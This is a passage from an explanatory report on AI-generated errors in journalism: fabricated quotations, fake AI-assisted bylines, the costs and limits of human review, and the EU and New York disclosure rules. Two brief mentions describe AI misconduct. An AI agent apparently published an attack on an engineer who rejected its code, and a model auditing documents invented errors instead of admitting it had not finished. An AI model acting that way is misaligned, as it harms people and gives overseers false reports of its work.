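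Ars Technica, another technology site, acted faster. On 13 February 2026 it published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear in the post it linked to. Readers noticed, including members of the site's own community, Aftermath reported, and Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said those things. Two days after publication the site replaced the story with an apology from its editor-in-chief, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The site later dismissed its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, who had co-written the story.

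Edwards's explanation shows how an AI quotation can get into a story that a person is writing. According to Futurism, he said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) lists ChatGPT as a second tool involved. A language model may paraphrase even when told to copy text exactly.

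The most extensive case involved Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. From October 2025 he was a fellow at Mediahuis, NRC's owner, and wrote about journalism and society in a Dutch and an English blog. He used large language models to help write the posts. The Irish Times (2026) reported that in one of the first posts he warned that such models threatened "the future of truth itself".

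In March 2026 an NRC journalist could not verify some of Vandermeersch's quotations. The newspaper then compared his posts with the news articles and scientific studies they cited. In 15 of the 53 posts, it found dozens of quotations that were not in those publications, according to Democrat Online's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026). Seven of the people he had quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reported that Mediahuis had suspended him. The problem had lasted up to five months.

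A simple search would have exposed most of these quotations. A journalist can copy five or six consecutive words from the quotation and look for them in the source. If they are missing, the quotation is wrong or comes from somewhere else. This takes seconds when the source is a blog post or a study in the same language. Checking a recording takes longer, and for a translated quotation the journalist must find and read the original passage. The search works only if the article names a source. Ars Technica linked to Shambaugh's blog and Vandermeersch cited his publications, so outsiders could check the quotations, which the newsroom had not done.

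### The newsroom did not know

An editor can check a quotation against its source only if the source exists. In May 2025 Wired published a freelancer's story about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. The writer, who called herself Margaux Blanchard, then made an editor suspicious by asking for payment in an unusual way. Two AI detectors classified the story as probably written by a human. Wired looked more closely at its details, corresponded further with the writer and concluded that the story was an AI fabrication.

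Wired removed the article within days. In a statement quoted by Talking Biz News, it later admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor. Stories by first-time contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker who tried to phone the couples would probably have found the problem.

Blanchard's work stayed up elsewhere for another three months. In August she offered Dispatch, a British magazine, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a decommissioned mining town. Its editor, Jacob Furedi, found that no such town existed. He asked to see the public records requests she said she had made, but she ignored the question. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found that at least six publications had run her articles and that she had sent editors links to them to appear legitimate. The outlets other than Wired removed her work only after Press Gazette contacted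 them.

Business Insider had published two of her first-person essays. It removed them and then looked for others with similar problems. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* counted at least 34 deleted articles under 13 bylines, and the total eventually reached 38. The editor-in-chief told staff that the additional essays raised concerns about the authors' identity or truthfulness, but did not say that AI had written all of them. First-person essays are vulnerable to this kind of fraud because the author is often the only source.

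Earlier bylines had also helped a columnist called Daniel Robson, whose articles appeared on several Canadian sites. In September 2026, an editor at Türkiye Today, a Turkish outlet Robson had approached, asked Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for him. Perreaux realised he couldn't, and told The Canadian Press that his heart sank when he heard Robson had refused a video call. Policy Options (2026) removed Robson's article because it could not resolve its concerns about his identity. Other Canadian sites also removed his articles, according to *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026).

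Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) reported that Robson had dealt with editors almost entirely by email. The outlet concluded that the persona seemed to have been created to attack Moroccan dissidents. Perreaux saw signs of AI in the material but considered the deception more important, and called AI an "accelerant". Propagandists used false names long before language models existed, but a model lets one person produce a steady supply of competent columns.

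On 19 June 2026, the news section of the journal Science published a story about how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. An impostor had written it, relying on Williams's record instead of building one. Science's editors and the scientists interviewed for the story had communicated with the impostor only by email, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026). Pangram, the detector used in the American newspaper audit, later indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and the first draft.

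Cutts (2026) reports in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* that the impostor wrote to scientists whom the real Williams had known for years, and that one found the email's tone confusing. On 24 August the impostor also pitched a story to Nature. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, became suspicious only after several rounds of emails. An editor at Nature warned Williams, as did editors at other science magazines, and she posted warnings on LinkedIn. Someone at Science saw her posts, and the journal removed the story on 16 September, 89 days after publication.

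The Columbia Journalism Review article describes the published story as accurate, although Cutts reports that two of its quotations came from other writers' stories. The story might therefore have passed a fact-check of its scientific claims. Science needed a separate check on the author's identity, such as a video call or a message to an address that Williams herself had published. When editors at the science magazine Undark insisted on speaking by phone to the writer of an elaborate history pitch, they found that she did not know the material.

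The Mississippi Free Press published a column on the gig economy on 7 April 2026 and later discovered, through an invoice in a different name, that the columnist was fake. The opinion editor then found that all the social media links in the author's email signature were dead or nonexistent. The portrait was AI-generated. The editor could have checked the links and portrait before publication, but he wrote that the column had not seemed out of the ordinary. He has since pulled three other columns that showed similar signs.

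Real writers have also kept their AI use from editors, sometimes without realising that it mattered. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a contributor in March 2026, after an AI professor complained publicly that AI had written much of one of them. The contributor said she had used ChatGPT only to proofread, suggest subheadings and improve some phrases. Crikey's rules banned any use of AI, but its editor admitted that nobody had sent them to the contributor. The same month, the New York Times dropped a freelance reviewer whose AI tool had inserted material from a Guardian review of the same book. A reader had spotted the similarity.

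### Who found the errors, and how quickly

The table compares the main cases. It gives the check that would probably have prevented publication, or at least revealed the deception.

| Case | Missing check | Who found the problem | When the outlet acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Sun-Times reading list | Look up the titles | Readers | Within days |
| Elle Belgium | Review by a named editor; notice to readers | Fact-checkers at VRT | After at least three months |
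| CNET explainers | Compare figures with sources | Outsiders, then CNET's own audit | After about two months |
| New York Times quotation | Search the speech | A reader | After 17 days |
| Ars Technica quotations | Search the blog post | Readers and the man misquoted | After two days |
| Vandermeersch's blogs | Search the cited publications | A journalist at NRC | After up to five months |
| Blanchard in Wired | Fact-check and senior edit | Wired, through a payment request | Within days |
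| Blanchard in Business Insider | Verify the author | An editor at Dispatch and Press Gazette | August 2025 |
| False Williams in Science | Contact the real writer | Editors at other magazines | After 89 days |
| Robson in Policy Options | Video call | An editor at Türkiye Today | September 2026 |
| Mississippi Free Press column | Check the author's links | Its own editor, through an invoice | The same month |

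Only two of these 11 outlets found the first sign of trouble themselves, both from payment details rather than the text. Asking for those details when commissioning an article, instead of after publishing it, would take almost no extra effort. But it would not always work, since Science paid its impostor and still did not discover the fraud.

How quickly an error is discovered seems to depend on who can notice it. Novelists know which books they have written, and an engineer knows what he has posted on his blog, so those errors lasted only days. Nobody outside Mediahuis or its newspapers seems to have exposed Vandermeersch's quotations, although dozens of them were online for anyone to check. The people he quoted may never have seen his posts. In the New York Times case, a reader raised the problem within a day, but the correction still took over two weeks.

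Outsiders often found only the first error, and a systematic check then turned up many more. Errors in one CNET explainer led to 41 corrections. Questions about two Business Insider essays led to the removal of 36 others, and a few doubtful quotations led NRC to 15 faulty posts. But Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) reported that a review of recent work had found no other problems, and the New York Times found none in its freelancer's earlier reviews. Still, an outlet that corrects only the reported error may well leave others online.

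### Rules that were already in place

Several organisations had rules against what happened. King Features barred its freelancers from using AI to create content, and the Inquirer called the reading list a serious breach of its internal policies. Ars Technica required labels on AI-generated material. Mediahuis said Vandermeersch had not followed its principles. Wired did not fact-check Blanchard as thoroughly as it expected its editors to check first-time contributors.

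Some of these rules applied to the wrong stage of the work. A ban on publishing AI-generated text mainly concerns writers who knowingly submit it. Edwards wanted a tool to find quotations for him, and Buscaglia said he used AI for background. Both could have thought they were doing research, yet text from the tools ended up in print. A rule requiring journalists to check every quotation against its source would have applied regardless of how they obtained the quotation.

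Other rules depended on someone noticing a breach, and nobody had that job. The Sun-Times had no editor for its inserts, and Crikey had not told its contributor about its ban. McClatchy is an exception because it had assigned a review and its reporters carried it out, but this did not ensure that they would catch the error.

### What a list of scandals cannot measure

These cases show how errors get through, but not how often. Tobitt's list relies partly on tips from readers and covers cases that became public. It does not count the AI-assisted articles that were correct, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

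Two of the cases do provide rates. CNET corrected 53% of its AI-assisted explainers, and 28% of Vandermeersch's posts contained quotations that NRC could not find. But people examined these texts because they had already found something wrong, so the rates are probably higher than for AI-assisted journalism in general. CNET's figure also includes articles corrected for vague wording, and it did not apply the same audit to the other 99% of its output.

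The list also underrepresents newsrooms whose own checks worked. In June 2025 the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, became suspicious of a restaurant article whose author turned out to live outside Canada. They checked their other commissions and strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them. When challenged, some of the writers gave false phone numbers for the people they claimed to have interviewed. The Grind delayed its issue and did not publish the articles. Most newsrooms that stop an error before publication have no reason to announce it, so the prominence of outsiders in the table does not prove that internal checks usually fail.

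Most published errors probably never become public scandals. In Russell and colleagues' audit of American newspapers, Pangram labelled about 9,800 articles as AI-generated. If 41% of those contained a hallucination, as in the researchers' sample, newspapers published about 4,000 faulty articles in a single summer. Even a quarter of that would far exceed the number of known cases. The known cases also come disproportionately from famous outlets such as the New York Times, Wired and Science, whereas the audit found more AI text at small newspapers, where fewer people are likely to notice a mistake.

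## What human review catches and what it costs

A reviewer can reliably stop an error only if they have the text's source, enough time to check the text against it, and the authority to halt publication. Review that meets these conditions is effective, unlike the nominal review CNET gave its drafts.

Having the source doesn't help unless the reviewer opens it. Many AI tools show short passages, called citation snippets, as evidence for their output. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees AI at the public broadcaster Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute for *From guidelines to architecture* that "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets." So she is sceptical about legal exemptions for text that a person has reviewed.

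Politico, the American political news outlet, has had problems with the other two conditions. MediaPost reports that its LETO tool updated summaries so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and factual and spelling errors reached the home page. Another Politico tool, Report Builder, generated false statements. The deputy editor-in-chief argued that the usual editorial standards did not apply to it because it was "outside the newsroom". If those standards do not apply, the editors best able to spot an error may have no power to stop it.

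### What three Norwegian newsrooms report

Newsrooms rarely publish what review costs them. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations, but none had measured it, so most of his figures are editors' estimates. He discloses that two of the three, Schibsted Media and the daily Bergens Tidende, help fund the media research centre he directs at the University of Bergen. He also discloses that he is preparing a grant application with the third.

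At Schibsted's VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks each suggestion before any journalist sees it. In October 2026 it rejected about one attempt in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. If VG's own rate is similar and every article ends up with an accepted suggestion, the second model filters out about 40 attempts a day that VG's journalists would otherwise have to read. The rejection rate doesn't show how often the first model makes mistakes, because some of the rejected attempts may have been fine and Trattner gives no figure for the bad ones that passed.

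Bergens Tidende, which Schibsted also owns, uses AI more narrowly, to write a short version of each finished story. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper's development editor estimates that a reporter takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check the short version, and an editor takes another minute or two. Writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten AI versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. The development editor reported "almost never hallucinations", and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

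A member of Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general, so both statements may be true. Summarising a finished story may produce fewer errors, and a reporter may also spot errors in the summary more easily. Trattner could not separate the two explanations.

Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in the mountain town of Røros, has tried AI on hundreds of stories and for a range of tasks since January 2026. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, Vold (2026) reports that the AI invented quotations, confused dates and sums, lost context, and drew conclusions more certain than the sources allowed. These errors arose when the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided where a person had to check. Fjell-Ljom has not yet built a set of tests it can repeat whenever the model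 or the instructions change, so it has no error rate to report.

Similar tasks have produced errors elsewhere. The Daily Beast experimented with AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's guardrails, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026). The Sacramento Bee's reporters missed an error in an AI version of their own story. Short texts and well-informed checkers probably reduce the risk of errors, but they don't remove it.

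### When checking costs less than writing

The cost of an automated text to a newsroom is the sum of three parts:

checking time + (chance of a fix × fixing time) + expected harm from missed errors

Automation is worthwhile only if this total is lower than the total for a human-written text, which also includes the time to write it.

The table applies this to one summary at Bergens Tidende, leaving harm aside for now. It counts "a few seconds" as six and is based on two assumptions: a fix takes as long as writing a new summary, and an editor reads the summary whoever wrote it, so the editor's time cancels out.

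| Minutes per summary | Fast check, slow writer | Slow check, fast writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's check | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Fixes (10% of writing time) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total with AI | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Writing by hand | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Time saved | 4.4 | 0.7 |

AI saves the whole newsroom a modest amount of time, between about 10 minutes and an hour and a half a day across 15 to 20 stories. If the editor would not have read a handwritten summary, the minute or two spent reading the AI's version has to be subtracted from the savings. That leaves 3.4 minutes saved per story in the best case and 1.3 minutes lost in the worst.

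Even rare errors could use up these savings. If dealing with a serious published error takes two working days, or 960 minutes, one extra error in about 1,400 summaries would cancel a saving of 0.7 minutes per summary. At 4.4 minutes per summary, it would take one in about 220. Bergens Tidende produces 1,400 summaries in roughly 11 weeks, so if it really has published no critical mistakes, it has probably saved more time than it has lost to errors. But this estimate leaves out the harm to a reader who follows wrong medical advice, or to a person falsely accused of a crime.

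AI saves less time when the checker did not report the story and has to read it first. Reading a 600-word article takes about two and a half minutes, which brings the total with AI to between 3.1 and 4.8 minutes. Compared with having the reporter write the summary, this saves 1.9 minutes at best and adds 1.8 minutes at worst.

Longer sources take far more time to review. The transcript of a two-hour council meeting might run to 18,000 words, or about 75 minutes of reading. A reviewer who did not attend has to read all of it to be sure the draft includes the main decision. A reporter working without AI would have to read it too, so AI saves only some of the writing time. An editor who checks only the statements in the draft also saves most of the 75 minutes, but can't see what is missing.

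Office workers report similar problems. Trattner cites the software company Workday's survey of 3,200 employees who use AI, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. He points out that the person checking the work in an office often did not do the original work and first has to work out what a right answer would look like.

But familiarity with the material does not guarantee that editing a draft saves time. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. They found that editing a draft could take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes the extra work to errors and unnecessary details. In the formula's terms, the chance that a draft needed fixing was too high.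 Dartmouth reports that adapting the drafts to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who have the source and enough time can still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Newsroom software can easily create the same conditions, for example if approving a draft takes one click but checking it means opening a transcript in another program.

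What managers tell staff about a tool may also affect how carefully staff check its output. Columbia Journalism Review reports that McClatchy, the Sacramento Bee's owner, tells its journalists that its rewriting tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Reporters who believe this have little reason to check whether the tool changed any facts.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which newspaper editors review AI drafts with planted errors. The nearest equivalent is a test on doctors by Biro and colleagues, described in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Between 65% and 75% of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Only one doctor sent no faulty replies, according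 to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the group considered the drafts safe.

The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing anything. That is well below the miss rate, so a doctor edited roughly three in ten of the faulty drafts and still left the error in. A newsroom that logs edits as proof of review would count those as successful checks. The patients were fictitious, and the doctors might have been more careful with real ones. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers might be even less alert if errors were much rarer.

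Other evidence is more favourable to expert reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much less bias. This suggests a reporter checking a summary of her own story is less prone to the bias than an employee clearing a queue of unfamiliar drafts.

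The best evidence from journalism is *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025), which followed five journalists in a student newsroom for 14 weeks as they used an AI tool to turn articles into short video scripts. An editor reviewed the first version of each of the 26 videos and found 15 problems serious enough to require refilming the whole video. The AI had introduced 11 of them, and 15 of the 19 minor ones. The students had accepted all of these and spoken the lines on camera, including "a little bird told me", which is a poor way to attribute information in a news report. When asked why they had kept such phrases, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

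Most of these problems concerned tone, length or clarity rather than false statements, so the study offers little evidence of how well an editor catches factual errors. It suggests that the person who worked with the AI is a poor final check, even after reading every word aloud. The students improved with practice and criticism, and the last scripts from two of them needed no edits. Two professional television journalists, whom the researchers studied separately, also accepted poor suggestions.

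Readers don't seem to sense unconsciously that a statement is false. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text. Their responses to hallucinated and correct words differed only when they consciously recognised the error. The paper suggests that recognising errors may depend on relevant knowledge, which would give a checker who knows the story another advantage.

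Fatigue makes human review less reliable. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked participants to judge whether news texts were genuine and whether a person had written them, and found that accuracy declined after about 30 texts. The exact threshold is doubtful, because the 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgments in total, so few can have read that many texts. The Reuters Institute reports that staff at the Indian outlet Scroll became so tired of reviewing AI-assisted work in detail that the outlet now limits how much of it they have to review.

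When conditions are better, human review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. In a separate simulation, editing a draft note took four and a half minutes on average. Omissions were particularly hard to spot.

### Why a second check may add little

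Suppose a reporter and an editor each miss 20% of the errors in AI drafts. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the errors get past both of them. But the same errors may be hard for both to catch, and if neither opens the source, both will miss every error that only the source would reveal.

The correlation between their misses, r, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people miss exactly the same errors. If each person misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is p² + r × p × (1 − p). When p is 20%, this is 4% + r × 16%. At a correlation of 1, the full 20% get through because the second check catches no additional errors.

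*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between language models that judged which of two answers was better. Among ten judges built on small, freely available models, the average correlation was 0.21. At that level, two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together let through about 7%. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that level, the same two checks would let through about 13%, more than three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

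Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But in the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of leading models from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07. At that level, about 5% of errors would get past both models if each still missed 20%. The small models were much less accurate, though, so they would miss more errors and raise more false alarms. The correlations could also be higher or lower when models check a news story against its sources, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

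A model can also report errors that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro searched documents for planted errors. It found 50% of them when given one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It invented errors instead of reporting that it had not finished, including a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the documents. Newer models would probably do better, but a newsroom that uses a model as its first checker should still give it one article at a time and check each reported problem against the text.

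A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. When Fjell-Ljom asked its model to summarise the minutes of a meeting, the summary several times included quotations, although the minutes contained none. Vold reports that having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. A simple program that searches the source for the exact words would be more reliable still, because the model tends to accept plausible paraphrases. The program can't detect a misleading quotation or a story that omits the main point, so an editor can use the time saved to look for those problems.

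### Whether every text needs a reviewer

One argument against reviewing everything is that it uses up the time automation saves. In an extreme example from a New York hospital system, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health workers used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The workers used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which added to the text staff had to review.

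Reviewing everything also becomes harder as output grows. Checking 200 suggestions a day at two minutes each takes less than seven hours, which a large newsroom can spread among its reporters. If checking a full article against its documents takes an hour, 200 articles a day would need 25 people working full-time. A publisher that automates to cover towns without reporters cannot afford that.

Some publishers have chosen to release imperfect products and improve them later. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* reports that the Washington Post launched AI-generated podcasts that contained errors. Some in its newsroom said a journalist who made such mistakes would deserve to be fired. Releasing a product early can work for a faulty search function, which the publisher can fix before most people use it, but a false news report may reach most of its readers before anyone corrects it.

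Matching the review to the risk is a better answer to the problem of scale. Fjell-Ljom gives a person the final say on any task that requires journalistic judgment or an assessment of sources, or where an error would have serious consequences. It uses fixed rules instead of generative AI where they are sufficient. Under a similar policy, a person would check every accusation, quotation and piece of health advice against the source before publication, while software might compare routine sports results with the data feed and a person would check them occasionally.

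How much review is needed depends on the task as well as the subject. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) found that some tools were good enough for summarising meetings, but that the results for research were "a disaster". The models have improved since then, so a newsroom would need to repeat such tests before deciding which tasks need less review.

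Checks across many articles can also reveal problems that no reviewer of a single article would notice. James Fletcher, who is responsible for AI policy at the BBC, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, a pattern that would show up across 10,000 texts.

Spot checks need larger samples than editors might expect. If an editor finds no errors in 60 randomly chosen articles, the true share of faulty articles could still be as high as about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the share is below 1%, the editor would need to find no errors in about 300 articles. Even then, the editor may have missed some errors, as the doctors did. To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a newsroom can plant some in a few drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before publication.

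## Rules on disclosure and on who answers for the text

A publisher that uses AI may have a duty to have somebody review the text before publication. It may also have a duty to disclose how it used AI, either to readers or to its own staff. If it has a duty to answer for errors, an identifiable person or company has to correct them, explain them and accept the consequences.

A publisher can meet one of these duties but not the others. We News labels its invented reporters as AI, but The Canadian Press could not reach anyone there to answer questions. The Sacramento Bee's reporters reviewed the AI version of their story and missed the error. Peter Vandermeersch wrote under his own name and was suspended for his false quotations, but some of them had already been online for months.

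### The European rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act links disclosure, human review and editorial responsibility. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording. Anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public "on matters of public interest", must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty does not apply if the text has both undergone human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company. A separate exception covers law enforcement.

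The Act therefore lets a newspaper publish AI articles that nobody has read, provided it labels them, and it doesn't require a label even on articles written entirely by AI if somebody reviews them and is responsible for them. A reader in the EU who sees no label can't conclude that a person wrote the article.

Most news falls within the rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count politics, public services, health, consumer safety and many economic and cultural subjects as matters of public interest, including at local level. One of their examples is an AI summary on a newspaper's website of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The rule also covers publishers outside the EU if they foresee that their text will reach readers there. It probably covers an American newspaper that sells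 subscriptions in Europe, but probably not a small-town paper with an occasional European visitor to its website.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A publishing group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a local site with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The fines are for missing labels, so a newspaper could comply fully with Article 50 and still publish a false accusation. The victim would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

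The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July, left the rule's wording and start date unchanged. The package did delay part of Article 50(2), which requires providers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page of questions and answers, mentions this extra time without limiting it to Article 50(2), but the guidelines do limit it. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the other transparency duties were not deferred. Articles published before 2 August need no label. An article that AI wrote in July and a newspaper published in September needs one unless the exception applies.

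### Whether nominal review is enough

The European Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance, by someone with relevant knowledge, that includes at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually exercises the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count.

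CNET's nominal review of its finance explainers would probably not have met this standard. Redazione Zero's AI verifiers could not replace a human reviewer either. RuntimeWire would have to label the stories that Merket reads only after publication, at least if it expects readers in the EU. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then rewrites it for another audience, the exception does not cover the new version, which needs its own review or a label.

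Because the test concerns only the examination of the text, reporters who read an AI version carefully but miss an error, as reporters at the Sacramento Bee did, might still satisfy it.

The strict reading may also be hard to enforce. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines also let media companies rely on their existing editorial processes. A newspaper that has never compared routine copy with its sources could argue that its usual process is enough, although that argument would conflict with the requirement to check facts.

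Independent experts drew up the code of practice, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate for showing compliance. Signing is voluntary, but publishers that sign place an "AI" icon or an equivalent label where readers will see it at once, for example near the headline. According to *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, media companies already subject to editorial standards can use their existing procedures to qualify for the exception. Other publishers need a policy that sets out who is responsible and how review works. Neither group has to document the review of each article.

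A regulator investigating a suspicious article could find that the newsroom has a good policy but no evidence that anyone followed it. A newsroom could solve this by recording who reviewed each draft, when, and which sources they opened. National authorities will supervise most publishers under the EU's Omnibus (EUR-Lex). They can act on complaints, but a reader who doesn't know that AI wrote an article has little reason to complain about a missing label.

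### New York's bill and Politico's union contract

New York's legislature has passed the FAIR News Act, which would require disclosure of AI use in news. In New York State Senate's *Fahy, Rozic Introduce NY FAIR NEWS Act to Protect Journalists* (2026), the bill's sponsors said it would require disclaimers when publishers use AI in "any published news content", and require news organisations to tell their own journalists how they use AI. By the time it passed, the bill required disclosure to readers for content that AI had "substantially or wholly generated", according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. A reporter's story with an AI-generated headline would have needed a disclaimer under the sponsors' description, but probably not under the later one.

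Whittaker (2026) reported in June, in *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*, that the Senate had passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1. It then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. There is no confirmation that she has signed it, so publishers can't yet treat it as law.

Hochul may veto a bill even when it passes by a large majority. In November 2026 she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate, even though it had passed almost unanimously (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content and might violate free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act is narrower because it covers only news, but it would also require news organisations to print certain content, which may raise a more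 serious constitutional problem. Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* reports both union support for the bill and First Amendment concerns about it.

Unions can also negotiate rules. Politico's contract with its journalists' union requires 60 days' notice of new technology that would materially affect their jobs, and human oversight when AI assists newsgathering. The union took the company to arbitration over two error-prone AI tools, LETO and Report Builder. In late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the agreement, and rejected management's argument that the contract did not cover Report Builder because it was outside the newsroom.

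Union members, unlike regulators or readers, can see which tools a newsroom uses, and a contract gives them a way to challenge management. But the contract protects only the staff it covers. A reader misled by one of Politico's summaries could not enforce the clause on human oversight, and a freelancer probably couldn't either.

### The Financial Times

*Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) gives the most detailed account of one newsroom's rules. Lohn and Simon interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists at the Financial Times between May and July 2025 and studied its internal documents. Liz Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI at the time, which gave her unusual access but also an interest in the outcome. The two did not interview ordinary reporters, so the study is better evidence of what managers intend than of what happens at a busy news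 desk.

Panels at the Financial Times consider proposed uses of AI and decide what to disclose. Lohn and Simon identify nine factors that influence these decisions: legal and supplier requirements, other publishers' practice, the type of task, the amount of human oversight, the novelty of the system, readers' expectations, the risk of error, commercial secrets and space on the page. The general principle is that disclosure should be more prominent when AI does more of the work and people check less of it. When in doubt, staff disclose by default.

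The newspaper's chatbot, Ask FT, answers subscribers' questions without human review, so it carries a stronger notice than the bullet-point summaries on articles. Software that helps staff make articles easier to find in search engines has no notice, because readers don't see its output directly. Suppliers require some notices. Google, for example, required a particular logo and a paragraph in capital letters for translations.

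The study describes the bullet-point summaries as unreviewed before publication in one passage, but as human-reviewed in a caption. The inconsistency may reflect a change in progress, since managers described a new feature that would remove the human reviewer for the first time. The difference matters because Article 50(4) would require a label on an unreviewed summary about a matter of public interest, but not on a reviewed one.

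Newsroom staff must review AI output as if they had created it themselves. One editor told the researchers that if an AI summary contains an error, the reporter's "name is on the line just as before". The editing system also reminds journalists that AI text may contain hallucinations, and the company is working on highlighting the passages most likely to be wrong. Highlighting could help reviewers focus, but they might then read the other passages less carefully.

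Managers described several practical problems. One estimated that at most a couple of hundred of the company's 3,500 employees, about 6%, had read its guidance on responsible AI. Labels were less clear on phones than on larger screens. Some readers who saw an AI tool beside an article assumed that AI had written the article too. Another manager expected staff to rely more on the tools as they came to trust them, which would weaken the review that the policy depends on.

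### What a byline means

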